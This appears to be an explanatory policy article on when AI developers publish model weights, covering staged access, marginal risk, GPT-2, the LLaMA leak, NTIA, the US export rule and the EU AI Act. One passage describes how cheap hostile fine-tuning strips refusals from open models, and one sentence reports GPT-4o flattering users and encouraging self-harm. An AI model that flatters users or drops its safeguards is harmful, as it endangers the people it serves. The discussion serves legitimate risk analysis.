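# Default presumptions for releasing model weights, and staged access frameworks

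## What publishing weights does, and what a default presumption is

An AI model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model turns inputs, such as questions, into useful outputs. Some developers keep the file private and sell access to the model. Others publish it, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. Since 2019, developers, researchers and governments have argued over whether to publish the weights of capable models, and much of the argument concerns what to do when nobody knows how dangerous a model is. The decision then depends on a default presumption, under which the developer either may publish unless someone shows that the model is dangerous, or must withhold the weights until someone shows that it is safe.

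### Downloading a model and using a hosted one

With hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's servers, and users send requests to the model through a chat application or an API (an interface that lets other software send the requests). With an open-weight model, users have their own copy of the weights. According to a July 2024 report by NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, they can then fine-tune the model (train it further on new data), shrink it to fit cheaper hardware, or merge it with other models. All of this takes far less money and skill than training a model from scratch.

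Open-weight models are not necessarily open source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code, so outsiders can run and change the model but cannot rebuild it.

Not everyone who downloads a large model can run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimated that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed at least eight high-end graphics processors, which cost about $200,000, not including servers. That barrier is falling. *Edition 15* of an industry newsletter (Patience, 2026) reports that Meta's Muse Spark Open, which is roughly twice as large, runs on two Mac Studio desktop computers.

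### Three facts about publication

A developer cannot take back published weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 outside testers found that an updated GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a file, which hinders casual misuse, but anyone with a private copy can post it again. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, notes that a developer can still release a closed model's weights at any later date.

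The developer also loses the ability to see how the model is used. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists five things an operator can do while it controls access: monitor, throttle, revoke, patch and retire. The operator can do none of these to a downloaded copy, and a repaired version helps only users who choose to install it. Some monitoring may still be possible, because many people run open models on commercial hosting platforms. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) observe in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that these platforms can tell which models they are serving and could cooperate with developers on monitoring. This would not cover models run on private machines.

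Finally, whoever holds the weights can remove a model's safeguards. They can train away its refusals of dangerous requests and switch off any separate filters the developer added. Casper and colleagues report that dozens of steps of hostile fine-tuning undo most refusal training, and that the best defences have withstood only several hundred steps when outsiders attacked them. Even an attack of several thousand steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Leaving hazardous material out of the training data works better, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a tenfold advantage over defences that developers add afterwards. But a model trained this way can still answer questions about a dangerous subject if someone pastes in a textbook. Developers therefore have to test a version without refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, to know what they are about to publish.

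Hosted models also have weaknesses. Users trick them with crafted prompts, and customers have used paid fine-tuning services to remove the models' refusals. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed release is safe in itself. However, the host can still respond to these attacks.

### What users and researchers gain

Open weights let outsiders inspect a model. Auditors can look for biases and flaws, compare the developer's statements with the model's behaviour, and attack the model with the same tools an adversary would use. But the weights do not show the training data, the labour behind it, or the effects of the model once in use.

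Publishing weights makes more research possible. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, requires access to its parameters. Replication requires a model that stays the same, but companies regularly retire hosted models that published results depend on. Some experiments also need a model without safety filters. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of simulating how people behave online, including their toxic speech, which most hosted models would suppress.

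Running a model locally gives users privacy, because a hospital or bank can process confidential records without sending them to the developer. No developer can offer this privacy without giving up the ability to monitor how the model is used.

Publishing weights can make it easier to compete, because a firm can build a product on an open model without paying for training, and can adapt it to a language or trade that large developers neglect. Patience argues that open-weight models limit what closed developers can charge, even where the open models win few customers. Open models do little to reduce concentration further up the supply chain, in chips and computing. The size of the economic gain is uncertain. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found few studies of open-weight AI itself and had to infer its value from research on open-source software.

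Independence from a supplier began to look like a practical benefit in June 2026, when Anthropic cut off every customer from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to comply with a US government order. In *Anthropic Fable 5 的72小时后禁封，彻底引爆了开源AI？*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT168, 李 (2026) described how investors and companies immediately turned to models that firms can run on their own servers, where no one else can switch them off.

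### The range of access

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels of release, from fully closed to fully open, and later authors have refined the list. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, identifies one sharp break in the list, where the weights become public. The table gives the five levels that matter most for release decisions. Its last column comes from *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which assigns each level a multiplier for how much of a model's potential for misuse hostile actors can still reach, with general hosted access set at 1.

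| Level | What users can do | What the developer can still do | Assumed exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff alone use the model | Everything, including deletion | About 0 |
| Vetted access | Approved users send requests | Check, limit or expel each user | 0.001 to 0.09 |
| General hosted access | Anyone with an account sends requests | Monitor, patch, suspend accounts, withdraw the model | 1 |
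| Hosted fine-tuning | Customers retrain a version on the developer's servers | The same, and screen the training data | No figure |
| Public weights | Anyone runs, alters and passes on the model | Publish advice and newer versions | 2 |

The multiplier for vetted access is a range because identity checks stop nearly all unskilled actors, but a state can pose as a legitimate customer. These multipliers are modelling assumptions, not measurements. Under them, opening a vetted model to the general public increases exposure at least elevenfold, and publishing the weights afterwards only doubles it, so vetting users reduces exposure more than withholding the weights does. However, the multipliers do not account for the fact that a developer can end public access to a hosted model but cannot withdraw published weights.

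Staged access means moving along this range in steps, with a decision at each one. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI first had vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model, then widened hosted access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Staged access can also fail if the weights leak, as they did 12 days after Stability AI began offering hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022.

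### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what people can already do with available models and tools. A model that recites facts from an encyclopaedia adds little risk, even if the facts are alarming. Kapoor and colleagues set out the fullest version of this idea in a six-step analysis. The analyst identifies the threat and who would carry it out, establishes how large the risk is without open models, lists existing defences, looks for evidence that open models increase the risk, asks how easily defenders could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties.

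Six of the seven published misuse studies they checked against these steps were incomplete. They also ran two trials of their own. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had such tools and no one had documented successful use of open models. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because open image models had made them easy to produce, which once took skill. They made the software judgment in early 2024. Two years later, Anthropic held back its Mythos model from general release because of its abilities in that field.

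An estimate of marginal risk depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes two baselines, the world before modern AI and the most risk-enabling models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. If each release is compared only with available models, every one can look harmless while total risk rises. Ten successive releases that each raised total risk by 5 per cent would leave it 63 per cent higher. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes company policies that go further and permit weaker safeguards once a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. NTIA adopted marginal risk as its test, but added that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to distribute another.

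Marginal risk alone is also not enough to decide whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot weigh the added risk against the benefits or account for the downsides of not publishing.

### Three rules for unclear evidence

Lawyers have long used defaults of this kind, which they call burdens of proof. A burden of proof determines which party loses if the proof falls short, and how much proof is enough. Justice O'Connor, writing for the US Supreme Court in the Greenwich Collieries case of 1994, described a pure example, in which the Department of Labor let workers win certain claims for work-related illness and injury whenever the evidence was evenly balanced. The Court struck the practice down. A default presumption about model weights serves the same purpose, and three versions of it recur.

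A presumption of *publish unless danger is shown* puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict release. The software platform GitHub took this position in its comments to NTIA, arguing that the available evidence of marginal risk did not justify government restrictions. On this view, the benefits of openness are visible and widespread, and the harms are mostly conjecture. But NTIA conceded that the evidence needed to justify a restriction might appear only after the model had been released.

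*Withhold unless safety is shown* puts the burden of proof on the developer. Özcan and colleagues would open models only on credible evidence that someone can mitigate the risks, and *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) recommends giving weights to as few people as possible until tests can confidently rule out dangerous abilities. The best argument for this rule is that a developer can publish withheld weights later but cannot recall published ones. However, developers may be unable to prove safety, and requiring certainty would turn the rule into a ban. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous and "cannot show that it is safe". The same month, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop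 weapons of mass destruction.

Under *Compare with what is already available*, the question is whether a model is more dangerous than its predecessors and rivals, rather than whether it is dangerous. This is easier to test, but it also makes the slow climb described above more likely. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it "a slippery slope" when developers measure each open release only against the last one.

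A hypothetical case shows how much the choice of default matters. A developer removes the refusals from a new model and tests it on laboratory troubleshooting in biology. Experts regard a score of 60 as dangerous. The model scores 58, with a margin of error of plus or minus 6 points, so its true ability lies between 52 and 64.

Under *publish unless danger is shown*, the critics must show that the model scores 60 or more. They cannot, so the developer publishes. Under *withhold unless safety is shown*, the developer must show that the model scores below 60. It cannot, so the weights stay private. The decision can also depend on the baseline used for comparison. Suppose the rule permits any model that adds no more than 10 points to the baseline. If the baseline is the best open-weight model already in circulation, which scores 59 with the same margin of error, the new model adds at most 7.5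 points and the developer publishes. If the baseline is a person with a search engine and no AI, who scores 35, the new model adds at least 14.5 points and the developer withholds it.

The test result was the same throughout. The comparison can also be uncertain. If the rival model had scored 54, the addition would be anywhere between zero and 12.5 points, and someone would still have to decide whether to release the weights when the evidence is inconclusive. Staged access postpones that decision. Tse and colleagues recommend restricted or staged release for models in a middle zone of tolerable risk, and vetted users might well narrow the margin of error. If they don't, the developer faces the same decision at the last step, where the weights become public.

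Decision-makers seldom write down the rule they are following, and the default often becomes visible only when someone changes it. Each change between 2019 and December 2026 raises five questions: what the default was, what event occurred, what rule changed, who decided, and whether the change lasted. Who decided and whether the change lasted bear most directly on whether AI development has been securitised, meaning moved out of ordinary politics and into emergency measures.

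## GPT-2 in 2019 and LLaMA in 2023: release in steps, and a leak

Before 2019, AI researchers generally published their code and weights along with their papers so that colleagues could check the results and build on them. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a dissertation based on 42 interviews with people in the field, Toby Shevlane writes that models spread with a kind of "diplomatic immunity" because researchers treated them as scientific results rather than as hazardous machines. In 2019, OpenAI departed from this default by releasing its language model GPT-2 in four steps. In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA models only to approved researchers, but the weights leaked a week later.

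### Four releases in nine months

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which it had trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), warned that people could use such a model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages.

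OpenAI therefore published only a much smaller version and withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model, but expected the delay to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences.

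This came close to the rule *withhold unless safety is shown*. OpenAI reported no misuse and acted on the possibility that people might misuse the model. But in February it did not say what evidence would lead it to publish the model, or when it might do so.

In May, OpenAI announced a plan for staged release, which it defined as publishing a family of models gradually, with time after each step to study the effects. OpenAI's report on the process, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), gives the dates and sizes in the table. The last column shows how credible people found each model's text in a Cornell University survey, which OpenAI reported with the final release.

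| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Published alongside | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper and code for generating text | No figure |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, and a simple detector | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | First version of the report, and a template contract for sharing models | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and an updated report | 6.91 |

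### What OpenAI and its partners found

Four outside institutions studied the models between releases. Cornell tested whether readers believed the text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might use it. The University of Texas at Austin worked on detection, and the University of Oregon on bias. OpenAI gave partners the larger versions early, either as a file or through hosted access. The standard contract barred partners from passing the model on or using it commercially. Partners had to report every four weeks and submit papers to OpenAI 30 days before sending them to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

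Cornell found that credibility rose by 0.65 points between the second and third sizes, but by only 0.19 between the third and the largest. OpenAI said the smaller increase made it more inclined to publish the full model. This was an early use of marginal risk, and it shows how each step of a staged release can raise the baseline for the next. OpenAI measured the added risk against the 774-million-parameter model, which it had itself published three months earlier. The full model's credibility was 0.84 points higher than the May model's.

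The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and found that it could then produce consistent propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI's best detector recognised text from the largest model about 95 per cent of the time, but OpenAI had estimated in its August update that a detector in real use would probably need to be 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accurate.

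The difference matters because people wrote most online text at the time. Suppose a website receives a million posts, of which 10,000 are synthetic, and a detector classifies 95 per cent of each kind correctly. It catches 9,500 synthetic posts but also flags 49,500 human ones, so about five in six flags are wrong. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, it would wrongly flag 990 human posts.

OpenAI also watched online forums where people had previously organised disinformation and harassment. It saw some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly soon after the press coverage in February, but found no one writing code to do it. The people involved seemed to have little technical skill. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that this monitoring could miss governments and sophisticated criminals, the groups best equipped to misuse the model.

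By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Two students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he would publish his own version, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and other researchers. By November others had released larger language models, and OpenAI said it was completing its original plan mainly to give the field an example of a full staged release.

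OpenAI said it published the last model because it had found no strong evidence of misuse, people were already using the smaller versions for writing and programming tools, and the full weights would help researchers build detectors. It also accepted that motivated groups could build such a model anyway. None of this showed that GPT-2 was safe, and the Middlebury and detection results suggested it was not. OpenAI had withheld the weights in February because they might cause harm. By November it treated the lack of observed harm as enough reason to publish them, so its default in practice had become *publish unless danger is shown*.

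### Publicity stunt or rehearsal

Many machine-learning researchers thought OpenAI was seeking publicity. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recalled at the end of 2019 that these researchers also objected to the damage to openness, since outsiders could not easily check the results. People working on AI policy mostly favoured OpenAI's approach, even though they did not consider GPT-2 especially risky. The EFF, a digital rights group, criticised OpenAI for letting a few journalists use the full model before the announcement, which led to headlines about a robot apocalypse.

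Some critics doubted that the delay protected anyone. In Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*, Sam Bowman of New York University said it slowed down researchers without making a real long-term difference to safety. Jeremy Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, estimated that replicating the model would cost up to about $100,000, which would stop small organisations but not a foreign government trying to influence an election. Howard thought the delay would give society at least a couple of months to prepare but would leave fewer people able to build defences. He did not reach a verdict on whether it was the right decision.

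Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online magazine The Gradient, made a more general argument in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He wrote that society has to restrict physically destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, because knowing about a bomb does not protect anyone from it. Technologies that deceive, however, lose much of their power once people know about them, as edited photographs did after Photoshop became common. On this view, publishing GPT-2 would itself have been a defence. Zhang accepted that a short delay might sometimes help, but wanted OpenAI to commit to a release date. The argument is weaker for spam and automated abuse, which can do harm through volume even when nobody is fooled.

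OpenAI replied that the process mattered more than this particular model. It hoped GPT-2 would be a test case for developers of more powerful systems. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil society group to which OpenAI belonged, told MIT Technology Review that the staged release was "a useful experiment". The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* quotes the engineer Chip Huyen, who thought the staged release did little good in this case because the work was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a useful precedent.

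It is hard to say whether the delay prevented any harm. The lack of misuse could mean that OpenAI was right to wait, or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. The cost of replication also fell quickly. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) put the cost of training a comparable model at around $20.

The case for GPT-2's staged release as a rehearsal is better, though developers did not keep following the precedent in its original form. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington released their text generator GROVER in a similar way, and Hugging Face held back some of its models. But OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, through an API, and the large developers mostly turned to adding safeguards before release. The post *Staged release* describes how the term's meaning changed as a result. For GPT-2 it meant publishing the weights of weaker versions first,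 but for hosted models it can mean starting with few users or limited features, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos in 2026.

Another problem with GPT-2's staged release was that OpenAI chose the partners, set their terms and decided what their findings meant. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that auditors would not fear losing access if they published unflattering results.

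### Vetted researchers and a leaked file

Meta restricted access to LLaMA by user rather than by model size. On 24 February 2023 it offered four versions at once, with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), academics, people affiliated with government or civil society organisations, and industrial laboratories could apply for access, which Meta would grant case by case. The licence was noncommercial and focused on research. Meta let approved applicants download the weights, hoping that they would help reduce problems such as bias and false statements.

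On 3 March someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023) reported that Meta had begun taking applications only a week before. The files spread through BitTorrent, where users download from one another, so Meta could not stop the copying by shutting down one website. LLaMA was then the most powerful language model available to the public, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, and matched or beat much larger models such as GPT-3 on standard tests.

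The leak let people who were willing to break the rules get LLaMA, but everyone else was still restricted. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop this was "the worst place of all", because malicious users had access and most of the public did not. *Runaway LLaMA* gives the example of a Stanford team that followed the rules. The team had built Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that follows instructions, but held back its weights while discussing the matter with Meta.

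The two cases differ in who held the model weights. OpenAI withheld the largest GPT-2 model for nine months and could have changed its plans at any step. In August it said it might still withhold this fourth model because of misuse of the third or a partner's findings. It could not recall the models it had already published, but they were weaker. Such staging works only if developers can learn about the larger models' risks from the smaller ones, and only until someone else publishes an equivalent.

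Once a developer distributes the weights, keeping them private depends on every recipient. Suppose each has a one in a thousand chance of leaking them, whether on purpose or because of a hack, and the risks are independent. With four recipients, the weights have a 99.6 per cent chance of staying private. With 1,000, the chance falls to 37 per cent, and with 5,000 it is below 1 per cent. Solaiman and colleagues warned in 2019 that adding partners makes a premature release more likely. OpenAI had four partners for GPT-2, while more than 100,000 people asked for LLaMA. Better vetting lowers the risk per person, but a developer cannot use a contract to get the weights back after a leak.

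### The senators' letter and Llama 2

After the leak, a Meta spokesperson defended the release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness, and Fortune (2023) reported that the company would continue its open research.

On 6 June 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on a U.S. Senate subcommittee on privacy and technology, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They argued that Meta should have expected the leak and appeared not to have seriously assessed the risks. They also complained that LLaMA would write a message from a fraudster posing as someone's son and asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, whether it had considered offering an API instead, and whether it had a policy on which models were too capable to publish.

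The senators acknowledged that open models keep a few companies from dominating the field and help researchers find flaws, and they did not ask Meta to stop publishing weights. But experts told VentureBeat that the letter threatened open-source AI.

The next month Meta released Llama 2 and removed the main restriction, so anyone who accepted its terms could download the weights for free, for research or commercial use. Meta (2023) argued that openness was safer because many developers could test the models and find problems quickly. *Llama 2* (2023), the accompanying paper, added that open release would spare small businesses the cost of building their own models. Meta cited the 100,000 requests for the first LLaMA as evidence of demand and did not mention the leak in its announcement.

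Meta took more precautions with the new model. Its staff and outside testers attacked the chat versions to find weaknesses, and it published a guide to responsible use and a list of prohibited uses, though the list depended on users' compliance. These steps addressed part of the senators' criticism, but Meta did not say that the letter had prompted them.

After LLaMA leaked, Meta loosened its default from *approved researchers only* to publication for almost everyone. One possible reason is that the leak had weakened the case for restriction. With LLaMA already in circulation, Llama 2 would have looked less risky compared with available models than it would have six months earlier. Meta did not make this argument, and it also had commercial reasons to publish. The senators noted that its chief AI scientist had called open models key to its commercial success. They had asked Meta to explain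 its decisions, but the company could still choose whether to publish the next model.

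## US and EU rules of 2024 and 2025: publication allowed unless evidence changes

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that told the Commerce Department to report on models whose weights anyone can download. *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023) suggested that this scrutiny could turn open models such as Meta's Llama into closed systems, but it did not. In July 2024 NTIA, the Commerce agency that wrote the report, advised against restrictions for the time being. The department's export rule of January 2025 did not cover published weights, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promoted them. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, also lets developers publish weights, though it places more requirements on developers of the largest models.

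### The options NTIA weighed

NTIA studied "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for general-purpose models that have at least tens of billions of parameters and could seriously threaten security or public safety. The report's chapter *Policy Approaches* sets out three options: restrict access to the weights, monitor the field and prepare to respond, or accept and perhaps promote openness.

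Restriction could mean a ban on wide distribution, export controls, or licences for firms that receive weights. The government could also make staged release mandatory. In comments to NTIA, Anthony Barrett wanted developers to begin with secured access and publish the weights only if no substantial risk or harm had emerged over a sufficient period. Such a law would have required what OpenAI tried voluntarily with GPT-2 and put the burden of proof on the developer.

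NTIA thought restrictions might keep dangerous tools, especially models trained on biological data, from criminals and rival states. But restrictions would also hamper safety research, could drive talent and investment abroad, and would achieve little if developers in other countries kept publishing. A rule for large models would miss some harms, because people make sexual images of children, and of adults without their consent, with open models well below the order's size threshold. Some commenters added that the First Amendment protects publishing weights, as some courts have held for software code.

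Promoting openness through subsidies or government purchasing would help small firms and academics, but NTIA feared that a hands-off policy would leave the government unable to understand new risks. It chose monitoring, although the government would have to pay for expertise in many fields and companies would have to hand over information.

### A default with a trigger

NTIA's *Recommendations* found too little evidence about marginal risk either to justify restrictions in 2024 or to rule out future ones. It proposed that the government collect and evaluate evidence, and act if the evidence crossed certain thresholds.

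To collect evidence, officials would list the harms that open models might cause, including unlikely ones. Each harm would have at least one indicator with a threshold, and a set of possible responses. For biological weapons, for example, the indicator might be how well a model guides a novice through a laboratory procedure, and one response might be tighter controls on the materials. Restricting weights would be the hardest response to justify. NTIA would consider intervening only once the marginal risks "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefits.

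This is the default *publish unless danger is shown*, but the government also says in advance what evidence would change its position. If a threshold was crossed, officials only had to consider a response. NTIA left the thresholds for others to set and warned that simple measures quickly become outdated. For example, Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several tests, although only the larger model was big enough to meet the order's definition.

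Much of the plan depended on monitoring closed models, because open models tend to acquire the same abilities later. NTIA called this delay the "policymaking runway". If a closed model developed a dangerous ability, officials would have that long to decide whether to let anyone publish the weights of an equivalent model.

NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively. Its *Geopolitical Considerations* acknowledged that foreign militaries were already experimenting with such models, but called the marginal risk from open ones unknown.

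The monitoring plan depended on Biden's order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, less than six months after the report. The revocation ended the requirement that developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. The AI Safety Institute, which NTIA had expected to test leading models, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and kept testing, but without the link NTIA had wanted between test results and a response. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes an assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 that the centre and its British counterpart published four days before the weights were due. This was early evidence of the kind NTIA had wanted, but a Chinese company decided whether to publish the weights. The following month, Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reported that the government's new voluntary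 review of AI models apparently left out open-weight ones.

### The export rule of January 2025

In its last week, the Biden administration put AI model weights under export control for the first time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, warned that advanced models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and could support powerful cyberattacks. It added entry 4E091 to the export control list to cover the weights of the most advanced closed models.

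According to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), the entry covered models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations, including any later fine-tuning. Exporters needed a licence for every destination. The Bureau would presumptively deny applications outside a group of 18 close allies, while companies from the allied countries could often use an exemption. The Bureau did not think any existing model met the threshold, but it expected the most advanced models to reach it soon.

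Published weights needed no licence, so the rule had opposite defaults for private transfers and publication. An American company would probably have been refused a licence to send a covered file to one customer in Brazil, but it could have posted the same file online for everyone, including that customer. The White House fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said that the rule did not inhibit publication in any way.

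The arrangement makes more sense as a defence against theft. The Bureau of Industry and Security set security conditions for data centres abroad that held covered weights. Operators had to keep the weights on dedicated devices and limit how fast information could leave through each interface. If someone could extract the weights through an interface within six months, the operator had to restrict that interface to a narrow, reviewed API. The conditions exempted intentional publication, which fits the aim of protecting secrets that companies wanted to keep.

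The Bureau reasoned that the economic and social benefits of publication without a licence "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models", according to *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay that quotes the preamble. The forum LessWrong rejected the essay under its rule against AI-written posts. Like NTIA, the Bureau left room for a different judgment later, by writing "currently", but it set no threshold for changing its view.

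Another clause tied the control of closed models to the strongest open one. Entry 4E091 did not cover a closed model less powerful than the most powerful published model; the reasoning was that nobody would bother to steal a weaker one. Suppose a company needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If any developer, in any country, then published a model trained with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>, the company would no longer need the licence. The clause wrote the rule *compare with what is already available* into law, so each record-setting publication could also loosen the controls on closed models. It measured power only by training operations, so a large but mediocre open model could have freed a better closed model from control.

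### Withdrawal without repeal

The Commerce Department had given companies until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May, it announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The department's objections concerned American innovation and dominance in AI, not the exemption for open weights.

The rule was not legally rescinded, though Woodward and Rogoyski, like many others, describe it as rescinded. A decision by Congress's audit office, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), found that the Commerce Department had issued two versions of a press release, one that "announced" a rescission and one that "initiated" it. The department had not taken the steps needed to repeal the rule, which was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in May 2026. GAO held that the decision not to enforce it was itself a rule, which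 the department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the old rule, since the government has five years to bring a case.

No replacement had taken effect. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported that the Bureau sent a final rule for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March. The official agenda had described a plan to rescind only "portions" of the 2025 changes. Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* cites an official who said the proposal never got past an early draft.

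The withdrawal made little immediate difference to anyone publishing weights, because the rule had already allowed publication. It did not change the underlying statute, which Commerce used in June 2026 for the order that suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 went beyond NTIA's neutral position. It praised open models because start-ups can use them without depending on a closed supplier, and because businesses and academics worldwide might adopt American ones as standards. It let developers choose between open and closed release, but said the government should create a supportive environment for open models, for example by helping researchers get computing power. It also told NTIA, which a year earlier had proposed monitoring open models for danger, to bring people together to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt them.

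The plan still called for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate leading models for national security risks. But it also made support for open weights a policy in its own right, whereas NTIA had treated publication as acceptable for lack of evidence against it.

### The EU's exemption and where it ends

The EU had meanwhile written a trigger into law. *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* lists four basic duties that the AI Act places on providers of general-purpose models: keep technical documentation, give documentation to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Article 53 exempts providers of free and open-source models from the two documentation duties, but they must still meet the other two.

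To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that allow only research or noncommercial use, or that require permission above a certain number of users. An open-weight model can therefore fall outside the exemption. Meta's first LLaMA licence would have been excluded for its limits on use, and Llama 3.1's would be excluded because it requires Meta's approval for products with more than 700 million monthly users.

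The exemption also ends when a model poses "systemic risk", meaning its capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American export threshold. The developer must notify the Commission and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate smaller models it considers equally capable. Providers of these models, open or closed, must test them (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

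A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of active parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens (fragments of text). Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, above the European threshold but below the American one. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model released in December 2024, used 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, a third of the European threshold. It still approached the performance of GPT-4 on several tests. The Commission could designate such a model despite its lower compute, but only after someone had noticed its capabilities.

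The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Signatories with systemic-risk models agree to examine four dangers in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. They set their own risk levels in advance, release a model only if they judge the risks acceptable, and report their reasoning to the Commission's AI Office. Safeguards must withstand attacks suited to the form of release, including hostile fine-tuning for an open model. The Code's list of possible safeguards includes staged access, such as starting with vetted users or not publishing the weights at first.

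For the largest models, the Code therefore comes close to *withhold unless safety is shown*, except that the developer decides whether its own model is safe enough. Signatories need not apply the Code's security measures to a model less capable than one already available for download, which is similar to the American clause on the strongest open model. Meta, then the best-known American publisher of weights, refused to sign, but it could still comply with the Act by other means.

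The duties for new general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. By December 2026, therefore, a developer faced penalties for publishing a new systemic-risk model in the EU without doing the required work. The Commission can also order a provider to withdraw or recall a model, but if the weights have already been published, this would stop only further official distribution.

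### If the evidence comes too late

NTIA conceded that a trigger for restrictions may be met only after the weights are published. The agency wrote that restrictions work best before a capability appears in any open model.

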